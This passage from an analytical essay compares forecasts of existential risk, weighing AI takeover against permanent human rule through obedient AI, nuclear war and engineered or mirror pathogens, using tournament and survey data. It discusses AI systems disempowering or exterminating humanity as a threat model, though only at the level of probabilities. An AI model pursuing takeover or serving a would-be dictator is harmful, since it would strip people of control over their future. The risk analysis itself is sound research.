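Hutchinson points out that transformative AI would bring new technology unusually fast, which could upset the balance of power. The threat to a ruler depends on who develops that technology. A government that ruled half the world would have to fear what the other half built, but one that controlled every capable AI system might have no rivals able to develop new technology.

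Space settlement might help a regime last. One commenter thought the first spread to other galaxies would probably be a lock-in event, since the values of the early missions would shape whatever came after. Hutchinson replied that she tentatively expected the first probes to leave fairly early, so faster ones could later overtake them. Overtaking them would prevent lock-in only if somebody with different values could launch the later probes. At the symposium, MacAskill suggested that star systems might be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled one could keep it indefinitely. But the same defences would also protect a rebellious colony from its ruler, unless AI systems loyal to the ruler ran every colony from the start.

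Even people who rely on lock-in have admitted that the case for it is weak in places. *Weak point in “most important century”* discusses a claim from its author's essay series, which argues that this could be the most important century for humanity. The claim is that transformative AI could produce societies stable for billions of years. The piece calls the author's main discussion of this claim "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it, though it links to informal notes by Riedel. The later paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman fills some of that gap, but it is mainly about what AGI would make feasible, and a feasible dictatorship may still be unlikely.

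Ben Millwood, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, questioned whether extinction is as special as she thinks. Preventing it this century affects the very long run only if the risk later falls to almost nothing; otherwise, it just delays humanity's end. People who expect the risk to fall usually cite space settlement, which would spread people too widely for one disaster to reach them all. Millwood pointed out that this spread might protect ideas and social structures in the same way. He still thought it reasonable to believe that only survival can be locked in, but that belief needs a further argument.

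Hutchinson partly concedes this point. She says that if the world after superintelligence is unrecognisable, there is little reason to expect locking things in to be as hard as it has been so far. She is now somewhat more concerned about risks other than extinction than she used to be, but is still unsure whether they are as important.

### Whether it is more likely than takeover

Several of Hutchinson's reasons for the shift among longtermists concern how likely each event is. Alignment looks more promising than many people expected ten years ago, which makes takeover less likely. It does not make permanent human rule less likely, because a would-be dictator needs AI systems that obey. If researchers learned to make AI reliably do what its owner wanted without addressing who owned it, the risk of permanent human rule could rise.

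Her second reason is the pace of AI progress, which she thinks gives a few people time to notice that controlling superintelligence would be useful and to plan for it, but may not give institutions time to stop them. If AI went from useless to superintelligent in days, hardly anyone would have time to work out how to use it to seize power, while governments could adapt if progress took many decades.

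The third is politics in the United States. She describes the federal government as unusually opposed to safety-focused AI laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than one might have hoped. Some people also think AI company leaders have turned out hungrier for power than expected, though she finds this less compelling.

Hutchinson suspects that other causes have changed people's minds without giving them good reasons to. The turnover of OpenAI's board made the ambition of people in the industry vivid, even to those who already believed they were ambitious. American politics has become more tribal. The coalition working on AI safety has also grown to include many people who find extreme concentration of power more plausible than extinction, so longtermists may have an incentive to emphasise concentration of power. She worries that she is herself deferring to the general mood.

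At the 2025 symposium, MacAskill judged lock-in this century to be "quite a bit more likely than extinction". Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much and that a lot might depend on what lock-in means. Neither judgement shows whether permanent human rule is more likely than takeover. The debate defined extinction as the end of Earth-originating intelligent life, so a takeover need not count as extinction if AI systems survive. MacAskill put the chance of passing the point of no return for extinction in this sense at perhaps 1% to 5% this century, and by May 2026 he gave a very similar event less than 1%. Lock-in could be brought about by an AI that had taken over, or by a democracy with excellent values. Lock-in can therefore be much more likely than extinction even if permanent human rule is less likely than takeover.

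### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026 MacAskill surveyed people at the Existential Security Summit, a small gathering of leaders in the field, and later reported the results in the comments on Hutchinson's post. Respondents ranked nine areas by priority, imagining that they were assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. In the combined ranking, concentration of human power through AI came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effect on how people reason, coordinate and make decisions tied for third with how to govern the world after AGI. Biorisk came fifth, followed in order by the character of AI systems, their welfare and rights, acausal trade, and the governance of space.

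Only 16 people answered. MacAskill gave "massive caveats" about the size of the sample and thought the respondents were probably unrepresentative even of the summit. With so few responses, a handful of different answers could reverse the order of two areas with similar scores.

He also reported Borda scores, which give an area points for its place on each ballot and add them up. Human power can come first on these scores even if a majority would rather send their capable person to work on takeover. In a hypothetical case where nine of the 16 put misaligned AI first and human power second, and the other seven put human power first and misaligned AI fourth, human power wins by 119 points to 107.

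The question also asked about priorities, which depend on more than probability. MacAskill estimates that people in effective altruism and AI safety put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into AI-enabled concentration of human power, and he thinks the shift is partly a correction of that imbalance. Suppose takeover is twice as likely but already has ten times as many people working on it, so each newcomer achieves a tenth as much. An extra person would then do five times as much good by working on concentration of human power. Biorisk's fifth place may likewise reflect respondents' views about where talent is scarce, so it doesn't show that they thought a catastrophic pandemic was unlikely.

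Concentration of power also includes many outcomes besides a permanent world dictatorship, such as a company dominating one country's politics for twenty years. The survey is decent evidence that some well-informed people now take human misuse of AI as seriously as takeover, but it gives no probability for either.

### AI takeover and AI risk as a whole

Takeover can lose first place even while AI as a whole remains a greater risk than pandemics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives takeover a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, permanent human rule through AI 4%, and engineered pandemics 3%. After good news about alignment, they cut takeover to 5% but raise human rule to 6%, because more would-be rulers could rely on their AI systems. Takeover now ranks second. If the two AI risks don't overlap, their total falls from 14% to 11%, which is still well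 above the 3% for pandemics.

This total groups risks by technology. It includes human rule because that rule could not have become permanent without AI. By the same reasoning, it should include a pandemic that a terrorist could not have started without a chatbot, although that would count as an engineered pandemic in a ranking by who is acting. Counting such cases under AI would increase AI's lead.

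Grouping the same risks by who is acting gives a different order. Dictators and people who release pathogens would together account for 9%, compared with 5% for AI systems acting on their own. On these estimates, AI would be the technology most likely to ruin humanity's future, but humans would be more likely than AI systems to ruin it.

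## How forecasters' rankings change with the outcome asked about

Most of the figures so far are invented or come from one person. Having many people judge several threats under more than one definition would better test whether the definition changes the order. The largest attempt to do this is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It closed shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so its AI estimates are now historical, but they still show how the rankings changed with the outcome forecasters were asked about.

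### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. They made forecasts alone, then joined teams, read one another's reasons and tried to persuade one another. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that months of debate and millions of words produced very little convergence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI.

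Forecasters can't be rewarded in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, so for dates after 2030 FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts. FRI also gave prizes for good explanations.

FRI asked about catastrophe, which it defined as an event that killed more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction, which it defined as anything that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. An AI that killed everyone except 4,000 people it kept in an enclosure would therefore have caused extinction, but not if it had kept 6,000. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history would meet even the catastrophe threshold, since the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population but took decades to do it.

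FRI moved the questions about pathogens to separate surveys before and after the tournament because it worried that a debate about how a pathogen might kill a tenth of humanity would produce dangerous ideas. In those surveys, it asked forecasters for numbers but not reasons.

### The two rankings

The table gives median estimates for the period up to 2100. The AI figures are from a post that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the nuclear figures are from FRI's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and the pathogen figures are from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Domain experts are specialists in the threat being forecast.

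| Threat | Superforecasters: 10% dead in five years | Superforecasters: fewer than 5,000 left | Domain experts: 10% dead in five years | Domain experts: fewer than 5,000 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% |

Superforecasters rank nuclear war first when asked about the death toll, at nearly twice the probability of AI, but they rank AI first when asked about extinction, at about five times the probability of nuclear war. Someone who trusts the superforecasters and uses a death-toll definition should therefore rank AI second to nuclear war, which Ord considered a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe.

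Counting natural and engineered pandemics together would almost change the order again. The superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, slightly more than they gave engineered ones. The two add up to 1.8%, compared with 2.13% for AI.

Domain experts rank AI first for both catastrophe and extinction, but the order of nuclear and biological threats below it changes. Biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction, while nuclear experts gave nuclear war 0.55%. Williams writes that every group considered biological threats the least likely of the three to cause either a catastrophe or extinction. This matches the superforecasters' estimates and the experts' catastrophe estimates, but not these extinction estimates. The claim may still hold when all the experts are pooled.

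The domain experts' columns also combine the views of three groups. About 30 AI experts judged AI, 13 nuclear experts judged nuclear war, and only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey on pathogens. If AI specialists exaggerate their own threat more than the others do, that alone could put AI first. Experts in other fields also judged nuclear war, which provides a partial check. They gave the same 8% for the death toll but 0.19% for extinction, about a third of the specialists' figure.

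Dividing each extinction estimate by the matching death-toll estimate gives a rough chance that a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity goes on to kill nearly everyone. It is rough because a ratio of medians need not match what any one forecaster believes. For superforecasters, this chance is about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear war and 1% for engineered pathogens. By their estimates, AI is less than three times as likely as engineered pathogens to kill a tenth of humanity, but 38 times as likely to cause extinction. This fits the argument that an AI, unlike a virus, could pursue the last survivors.

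The domain experts' figures fit that argument much less well. Their shares are 25% for AI, 7% for nuclear war and 33% for engineered pathogens, so AI's lead over pathogens shrinks from four times to three when the outcome changes to extinction. Seven people are too few to establish that engineered pandemics are as hard to survive as hostile AI, but the people who knew most about pathogens did not share the superforecasters' confidence that somebody would survive. The two groups also diverged between the two surveys, as the superforecasters cut their estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens about tenfold while the experts raised theirs slightly. Williams found that dropouts alone did not explain this. Respondents were not asked for their reasons, so it is hard to say why they changed their minds.

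### Why nuclear war leads on deaths

A war between great powers could kill hundreds of millions of people with the nuclear weapons that already exist. Forecasters disagreed about how to estimate the probability of this. Many forecasters started from a base rate of zero because no nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two in 77 years, depending on whether they treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as separate events. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Some also tried to count the Cold War's near misses, though nobody knows how close each one came to nuclear war.

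Many forecasters thought that killing 10% of humanity would take either a large number of nuclear weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Some believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause such a winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

Nuclear war is much less likely to cause extinction. Forecasters expected a great-power war to hit mostly the Northern Hemisphere, and countries have little reason to bomb remote places like the Arctic tundra or a small Pacific island. Superforecasters and nuclear experts differed by a factor of two on the death toll but by a factor of more than seven on extinction. FRI thinks this could mean they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

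Sceptics about AI made the same point about remote places, arguing that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing the people there. More worried forecasters answered that everyone might die as a side effect, for example if an AI cooled the planet, and that AI systems might need to succeed only once.

The ranking also depends on the date, as the estimates for 2030 and 2050 show, because someone must first build an AI capable of causing such a catastrophe. In each cell, the first figure is for AI and the second is for nuclear war.

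| By the end of | Superforecasters: 10% dead | Superforecasters: fewer than 5,000 left | Domain experts: 10% dead | Domain experts: fewer than 5,000 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% / 0.5% | 0.0001% / 0.001% | 0.35% / 1% | 0.02% / 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% / 1.83% | 0.03% / 0.01% | 5% / 3.4% | 1.1% / 0.12% |

For 2030, AI does no better than a tie in any column. By 2050, it leads in three of the four. A forecaster who now expects powerful AI much sooner than these forecasters did in 2022 would presumably expect AI to take the lead earlier.

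FRI and Hadshar report that, in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters reconsidered the risk of extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225% without that assumption. With it, the median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. So their low estimate came partly from doubt that AI would become powerful enough, but they thought humanity would very likely survive the century even if it did.

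### How firm the order is

The experts were not a random sample. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk and through a post on the EA Forum, and it expects its biorisk experts to be more worried than typical people in biosecurity. In the comments on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one person quoted the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so to arguments about extinction.

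People also have trouble stating very small probabilities. In a parallel survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds, such as one in a million, than when they answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, who are more used to probabilities. If answering in odds lowered every estimate by the same factor, the ranking would not change. But nobody knows whether it would, and the superforecasters' three extinction estimates are all below half a percent.

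The ranking may be more reliable than the individual estimates. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens, so much of the disagreement was about how dangerous the world is in general. Someone who thinks the superforecasters were too complacent about everything could multiply all their estimates by ten without changing the ranking.

AI's lead on extinction looks smaller if we rely on those who did best at reciprocal scoring. The top fifth of superforecasters gave AI a 0.088% chance of causing extinction by 2100, barely more than the 0.074% that all superforecasters gave nuclear war. Those 16 people may also have given nuclear war a lower figure, since high scorers gave lower estimates for every threat. FRI adds that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another,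 which may have made their answers easier to guess without making them more accurate.

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1%, but their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural events such as asteroids add up to only about 0.47%. Medians need not add up, and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind, but the gap is larger than their whole estimate for AI.

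When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, superforecasters gave AI the largest share even though they thought nuclear war was more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. They put nuclear war first only when asked to allocate $50 billion as if there were no existing spending, and only in the survey after the tournament. FRI suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin.

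### Outcomes the tournament left out

FRI did not ask about disempowerment, so the results do not give a ranking under a potential-based definition.

Someone using the superforecasters' figures to rank AI and nuclear war by existential catastrophe would start with the extinction estimates, 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear war. They would then add the chance of permanent disempowerment without extinction for AI, and the chance of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers for nuclear war. The figures imply a 3.93% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that leaves survivors. If about 8% of those catastrophes ended in such a collapse, the total for nuclear war would be about 0.39% (0.074 + 0.08 × 3.93), and AI would need some probability of disempowerment to stay ahead. Most people who worry about AI would assign disempowerment far more probability than this requires, but many superforecasters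 might not assign it enough.

Some deaths are also hard to assign to one of the tournament's categories. The biorisk experts gave much higher estimates for engineered pandemics than the superforecasters did, although the two groups' forecasts of bioweapon attacks and laboratory leaks were fairly similar. To explain this, Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen. Under the convention of classifying a catastrophe by who is acting, those deaths would count under AI.

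### Other thresholds and older estimates

The main tournament included two questions about smaller pandemics, one on engineered pathogens and one on natural ones. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and biorisk experts gave 10.25%. The superforecasters' estimate falls to 0.8% for the death of 10% of humanity and to 0.01% for extinction. Their estimate for engineered pathogens at the 1% threshold is higher than their estimate for AI at the 10% threshold. This doesn't make engineered pathogens the likelier threat, because the estimate for AI would also rise at the lower threshold.

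A 2008 Oxford survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked about three levels of harm: a million dead, a billion dead and extinction. According to Hadshar, the survey's estimate was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 and for AI causing extinction. Respondents apparently thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would go on to kill everyone. Williams gives the survey's figure for extinction by pathogens as 2.05%, so AI ranked well ahead of pathogens on extinction. But pathogens would have ranked ahead of AI at a billion deaths unless respondents thought that more than 41% of pandemics that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone (2.05 ÷ 5 = 0.41). Even the tournament's biorisk experts put a similar share at only a third.

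The forecasting website Metaculus has used thresholds of population loss. In FRI's comparisons, Metaculus forecasters give a 3.99% chance that AI reduces the population by more than 10% by 2100, and a 1.9% chance that AI causes extinction. They give a 0.17% chance that pathogens reduce the population by more than 95%. If extinction and a loss of more than 95% are close enough to compare, the forecasters considered AI about 11 times as likely as pathogens to kill everyone or nearly everyone. These estimates can change quickly. Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus's figure for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% about a year later.

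### How the tournament's AI forecasts have fared

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across that result and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

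FRI found no support for concluding that the experts were also right about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and a forecaster's accuracy so far was almost uncorrelated with how much risk they saw by 2100. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that trends would continue. A forecaster who underestimated how fast AI would learn mathematics could still be right that it will not cause extinction.

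A modest revision would change the superforecasters' death-toll ranking, however. If their estimate for nuclear war stayed at 4%, AI's 2.13% would have to grow by a factor of 1.9 to overtake it. The blog Astral Codex Ten scaled the superforecasters' AI estimate by the rise on Metaculus and got about 5%, which would put AI first. But it doubted this adjustment, arguing that the recent news was mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive, while most participants already expected it by 2100 and disagreed about whether it would be disastrous. When FRI asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most had not changed their minds.

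Two or three more years of AI progress might have persuaded more of the forecasters. But a new comparison would also need new estimates for nuclear war and pathogens, because AI could raise those risks too.

### Newer questions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth round, from June 2026, in which FRI asked about the date of artificial general intelligence and repeated a question from 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Neither question covers how AI compares with other threats.

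The ninth round, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, comes closer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that a catastrophe from any source kills more than 10% of the world's population, and for the probability that AI directly causes one on that scale. The two answers can show whether a forecaster expects AI to account for most of the danger. If AI accounts for less than half, its rank is unclear, because the rest could all be nuclear war or could be split among several smaller threats. Because the second question covers only catastrophes that AI "directly" causes, a forecaster might also leave out a pandemic that a terrorist started with a chatbot's advice.

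In that round, FRI also asked about democratic backsliding in the world's ten largest economies. Backsliding is related to permanent rule by humans using AI, but a country that loses its democracy can later recover it.

### Questions that join outcomes together

People in the AI industry often estimate p(doom), a loose term for the probability that AI causes a disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include a wider range of outcomes. Two people who both say 20% may therefore be estimating the probability of different outcomes.

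A written question can have the same problem. In a 2026 survey, AI safety leaders estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34.1%. Half the estimates lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The respondents chose to take part and work on AI safety, so their estimates may not be typical even of AI researchers. The larger difficulty for a ranking is that the question combines two outcomes without specifying a cause.

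Suppose two respondents both answer 25% (the numbers here are invented). Both attribute 2 points to an engineered pandemic that kills everyone and the other 23 to AI, but they divide those 23 points differently.

| | AI causes extinction | AI disempowers humans who survive | Engineered pandemic causes extinction | Answer to the joined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 18% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
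| Second respondent | 1% | 22% | 2% | 25% |

Under an extinction-only definition, the first respondent ranks AI far above pandemics, and the second ranks it below them. Under a potential-based definition that counts disempowerment, both rank AI first by a wide margin. Their survey answers are identical, so analyzing those answers can't show whose ranking depends on the definition. Surveying a thousand more people would make the median more precise but still wouldn't show this.

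One also can't work out the extinction figure by assuming that a typical share of takeovers cause extinction, because estimates of that share vary widely. If AI takeover accounted for the whole median of 25%, Greenblatt's original estimate that a quarter of takeovers cause extinction would give about 6%, while Yudkowsky and Soares's view that nearly all do would give close to 25%. Some respondents also said that permanent disempowerment is not necessarily an existential catastrophe if human values survive, so they may have given a high answer to the question as written while expecting a fairly good future.

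A rise over time would be just as hard to interpret. If next year's median were 35%, respondents might have become more worried about extinction or come to expect that people would survive without power. They could also have changed their minds about the likely causes, since some may count a human dictator with obedient AI as disempowering humanity.

FRI's later work shows that asking a broader question can greatly change how much forecasters appear to disagree. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger describes a study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. Yet both groups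 thought AI was about 90% likely to exceed human performance at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100.

FRI then asked both groups about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction caused by AI and cases where misuse or misalignment of AI at least halved the population and greatly reduced human well-being. The concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

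Karger takes this to mean that the two groups disagree largely about timing. That is plausible, but FRI lengthened the period and broadened the outcome at the same time. The sceptics might expect extinction in 2600, or a war fought with AI that leaves three billion people alive. FRI could separate the two explanations by asking the same 22 people about extinction alone over a thousand years, and about the broader set of outcomes by 2100.

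## When engineered pandemics overtake AI

No survey has asked for all the numbers needed to rank AI takeover against engineered pandemics by extinction alone. The published estimates are still enough to work out where the order would change. AI leads if

P(takeover) × AI's extinction share > P(pandemic catastrophe) × pandemics' extinction share

If we again assume that nearly every takeover would destroy humanity's potential, Ord's 10% for unaligned AI and Greenblatt's original 25% extinction share imply a 2.5% chance of extinction by AI. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30, or about 3.3%, so pandemics exceed AI only if more than 75% of the pandemic catastrophes he had in mind would kill everyone. If AI's extinction share is 20%, which fits MacAskill's more hopeful view, the chance of extinction by AI falls to 2% and the threshold for pandemics falls to 60%. With Greenblatt's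 revised share of about a third, pandemics could at most roughly tie with AI.

Ord's 3.3% covers only extinction and permanent collapse. Someone who accepts it and thinks that survivors would nearly always rebuild must believe that nearly all of it is extinction, which is more than the required 75%. They should rank pandemics first, by 3.3% to 2.5%. The tournament's forecasts imply much lower extinction shares, about a third for biorisk experts and about 1 in 80 for superforecasters. But those are shares of pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity, most of which Ord's figure leaves out. Multiplying his 3.3% by the experts' one third would give 1.1% and a comfortable lead for AI, but it would discount pandemics twice for leaving survivors.

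Being confident that survivors would rebuild is also a reason to doubt the 3.3%. Suppose a forecaster divides it into 1.5% for extinction and 1.8% for permanent collapse (these numbers are invented), then becomes convinced that survivors would always rebuild. Extinction's share of their total rises from 45% to 100%, but the total falls to 1.5% and AI still ranks first. A direct estimate of the chance that a pandemic kills everyone is therefore a safer starting point, if one is available.

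### How likely takeover has to be

The tournament's biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. If a quarter of takeovers kill everyone, AI ranks first when the probability of takeover is above 4% (1% ÷ 0.25). The table gives this threshold for other estimates.

| Estimate of extinction by pandemic | AI's extinction share 20% | 25% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
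| Superforecasters, 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Biorisk experts, 1% | 5% | 4% | 1.1% |
| 2008 Oxford survey, 2.05% | 10.3% | 8.2% | 2.3% |
| Ord, if all his pandemic catastrophes were extinctions, 3.3% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 3.7% |

Several estimates of AI risk are only just above 4%. Hadshar lists the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and infers 5.8% by the same date from numbers published by the philanthropic Future Fund. Neither figure is exactly a probability of takeover, but both are estimates of something close to it. Christiano's 22% for takeover is well above 4%.

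More recent figures tend to be high. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Some of these researchers may already mean extinction by "catastrophe", in which case it would be a mistake to multiply their figures by 25% to get the chance of extinction.

People who doubt that AI is dangerous may still have reason to rank it above pandemics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the sceptical group in the 22-person study Karger described gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 0.12% chance. That is far below 4%, but most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and against the tournament superforecasters' estimate for pathogens, AI needs only 0.04% to rank first. If the sceptics agree with that pathogen estimate,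 they should rank AI first by a factor of three.

So a forecaster has to be as doubtful about takeover as the sceptics and about as worried about pathogens as the biorisk experts to put pandemics first on this count. Some forecasters surely hold both views, but probably not many, since people in the tournament who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others. A scientist at the research organisation RAND, writing in Scientific American, calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". The scientist may hold both views, though a threat can be tangible without being likely to kill everyone.

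### Inputs that do not match

These calculations combine numbers that measure different things. Ord's 10% is the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by about 2120. If some takeovers would leave humanity's potential intact, his probability of takeover must be higher than 10%. If a third of takeovers would do so, the probability of takeover is 15%. If 25% of takeovers cause extinction, the chance of extinction from takeover is then 3.75%, which is more than Ord's whole estimate for engineered pandemics.

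Greenblatt's longer time frame has the opposite effect. He counts extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover, so his 25% includes some that would happen long after 2120. If a fifth of the extinctions he counts came after 2120, AI's 2.5% would fall to 2%, and pandemics would again need a share of only 60%.

The tournament's definition of extinction includes takeovers that leave a few thousand survivors, and Greenblatt's does not. If including them raised the share of takeovers that count as extinction from 25% to 40%, AI would outrank the biorisk experts' 1% at any takeover probability above 2.5%. But Greenblatt also counts people as dead if an AI altered them. The tournament's population count would include those people, which would lower the share again.

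ÓhÉigeartaigh's review uses "existential risk" and extinction risk interchangeably, and describes Ord's 1 in 10 as the likelihood of *extinction* from unaligned AI. On that reading, engineered pandemics can't match AI's extinction risk even if Ord's entire 1 in 30 for them is extinction. The review also contrasts that 1 in 30 with a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who judged the chance of extinction mainly from an engineered biological agent "extremely low". The definitions may explain part of that gap, because Ord's figure includes collapses without recovery. They would explain most of it only if Ord thought such a collapse far more likely than extinction.

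The estimates may not be independent either. In the comments on Hadshar's post, a participant who had put AI extinction at 22% suspected that many others had anchored on Ord's 10%. The question materials mentioned Ord's figure, and people may have treated it as the most pessimistic answer a reasonable person could give. If so, the tournament's AI forecasts are a weaker check on Ord's estimate than they appear.

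### Whether a pandemic could kill everyone

Little evidence from nature suggests that disease alone could wipe out a species as widespread as ours. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a finding that infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. He knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction. To do so, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached.

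Engineering might remove some of the limits on natural pathogens. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that progress in biology is also reducing the money, expertise and equipment that dangerous work requires, so small groups might one day cause a global catastrophe. Sceptics answer that a pathogen's properties are linked, so making it more dangerous in one respect may make it less dangerous in another. Governments and doctors would also respond, and a successful response in one country would prevent extinction.

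According to Williams, the tournament's forecasters disagreed about how hard it would be to engineer a pathogen that was lethal enough. Several thought making dangerous pathogens would be easier than defending against them. Many doubted that anyone would want a weapon that can't be aimed. The inability to aim it is a good reason to think most governments wouldn't release one deliberately, but it doesn't rule out an accident, and it doesn't apply to a group that wants to kill everyone.

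The biorisk experts' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is in some tension with their median forecast of zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050. The two are compatible, since a median of zero allows for unlikely attacks and the later date allows time for technology to improve. But Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of how a disaster would come about. The 1% also comes from only seven experts, which makes it a weak basis for a break-even of 4%.

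The best argument that some people would survive is that humans live in so many places. One tournament team counted two million people in the Sahara and about 10,000 in uncontacted tribes, and the tribes alone are twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another wrote that humanity would survive "the most extreme possible bioweapons" if a single tribe fully isolated itself. The teams made these points about AI, but the points seem more persuasive when applied to a virus that travels only with people.

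Mirror bacteria are the main reason to doubt that isolation would be enough. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by shape, so a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules might evade them. It might also escape the organisms that normally keep bacteria in check. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* warns that even a small initial population could spread widely through natural ecosystems and do irreversible damage. A tribe that avoided all outsiders could still be exposed through the animals and plants around it.

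The 2024 warning came with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists behind the warning had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their field until their own analysis changed their minds. Their warning is more credible because they were arguing against work they had once hoped to see done. They thought the ability to create mirror organisms was at least a decade away and would require major advances and a great deal of money.

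Later assessments have mostly repeated the warning, with more emphasis on the uncertainty. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization considers catastrophic harm plausible, though no self-replicating mirror organism exists. KZ24's Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that a scientific board advising the UN Secretary-General gave a similar warning in 2026. It adds that British scientific advisers were less sure, because the reversed structure that might hide a bacterium from the immune system could also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. A mirror bacterium would also find fewer nutrients it could use, according to The Straits Times.

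Speakers at a 2026 workshop of the US National Academies raised the possibility that natural barriers would prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism. They also called for research to narrow experts' disagreement about the risk. These were individual speakers' views, not findings of the Academies. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still call mirror life hypothetical, but report that some scientists fear it could pose an unprecedented global threat.

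All this is more about how bad mirror bacteria could be than how likely they are, and a ranking requires both. Suppose other engineered pathogens have the 1% chance of causing extinction that the biorisk experts gave, and AI has the 2.5% that follows from Ord and Greenblatt. Mirror bacteria would have to add 1.5 percentage points for engineered pandemics to match AI. A 10% chance that someone makes and releases a viable one this century, and a 15% chance that it then kills everyone, would be just enough. The 10% and 15% are invented, but neither seems absurd.

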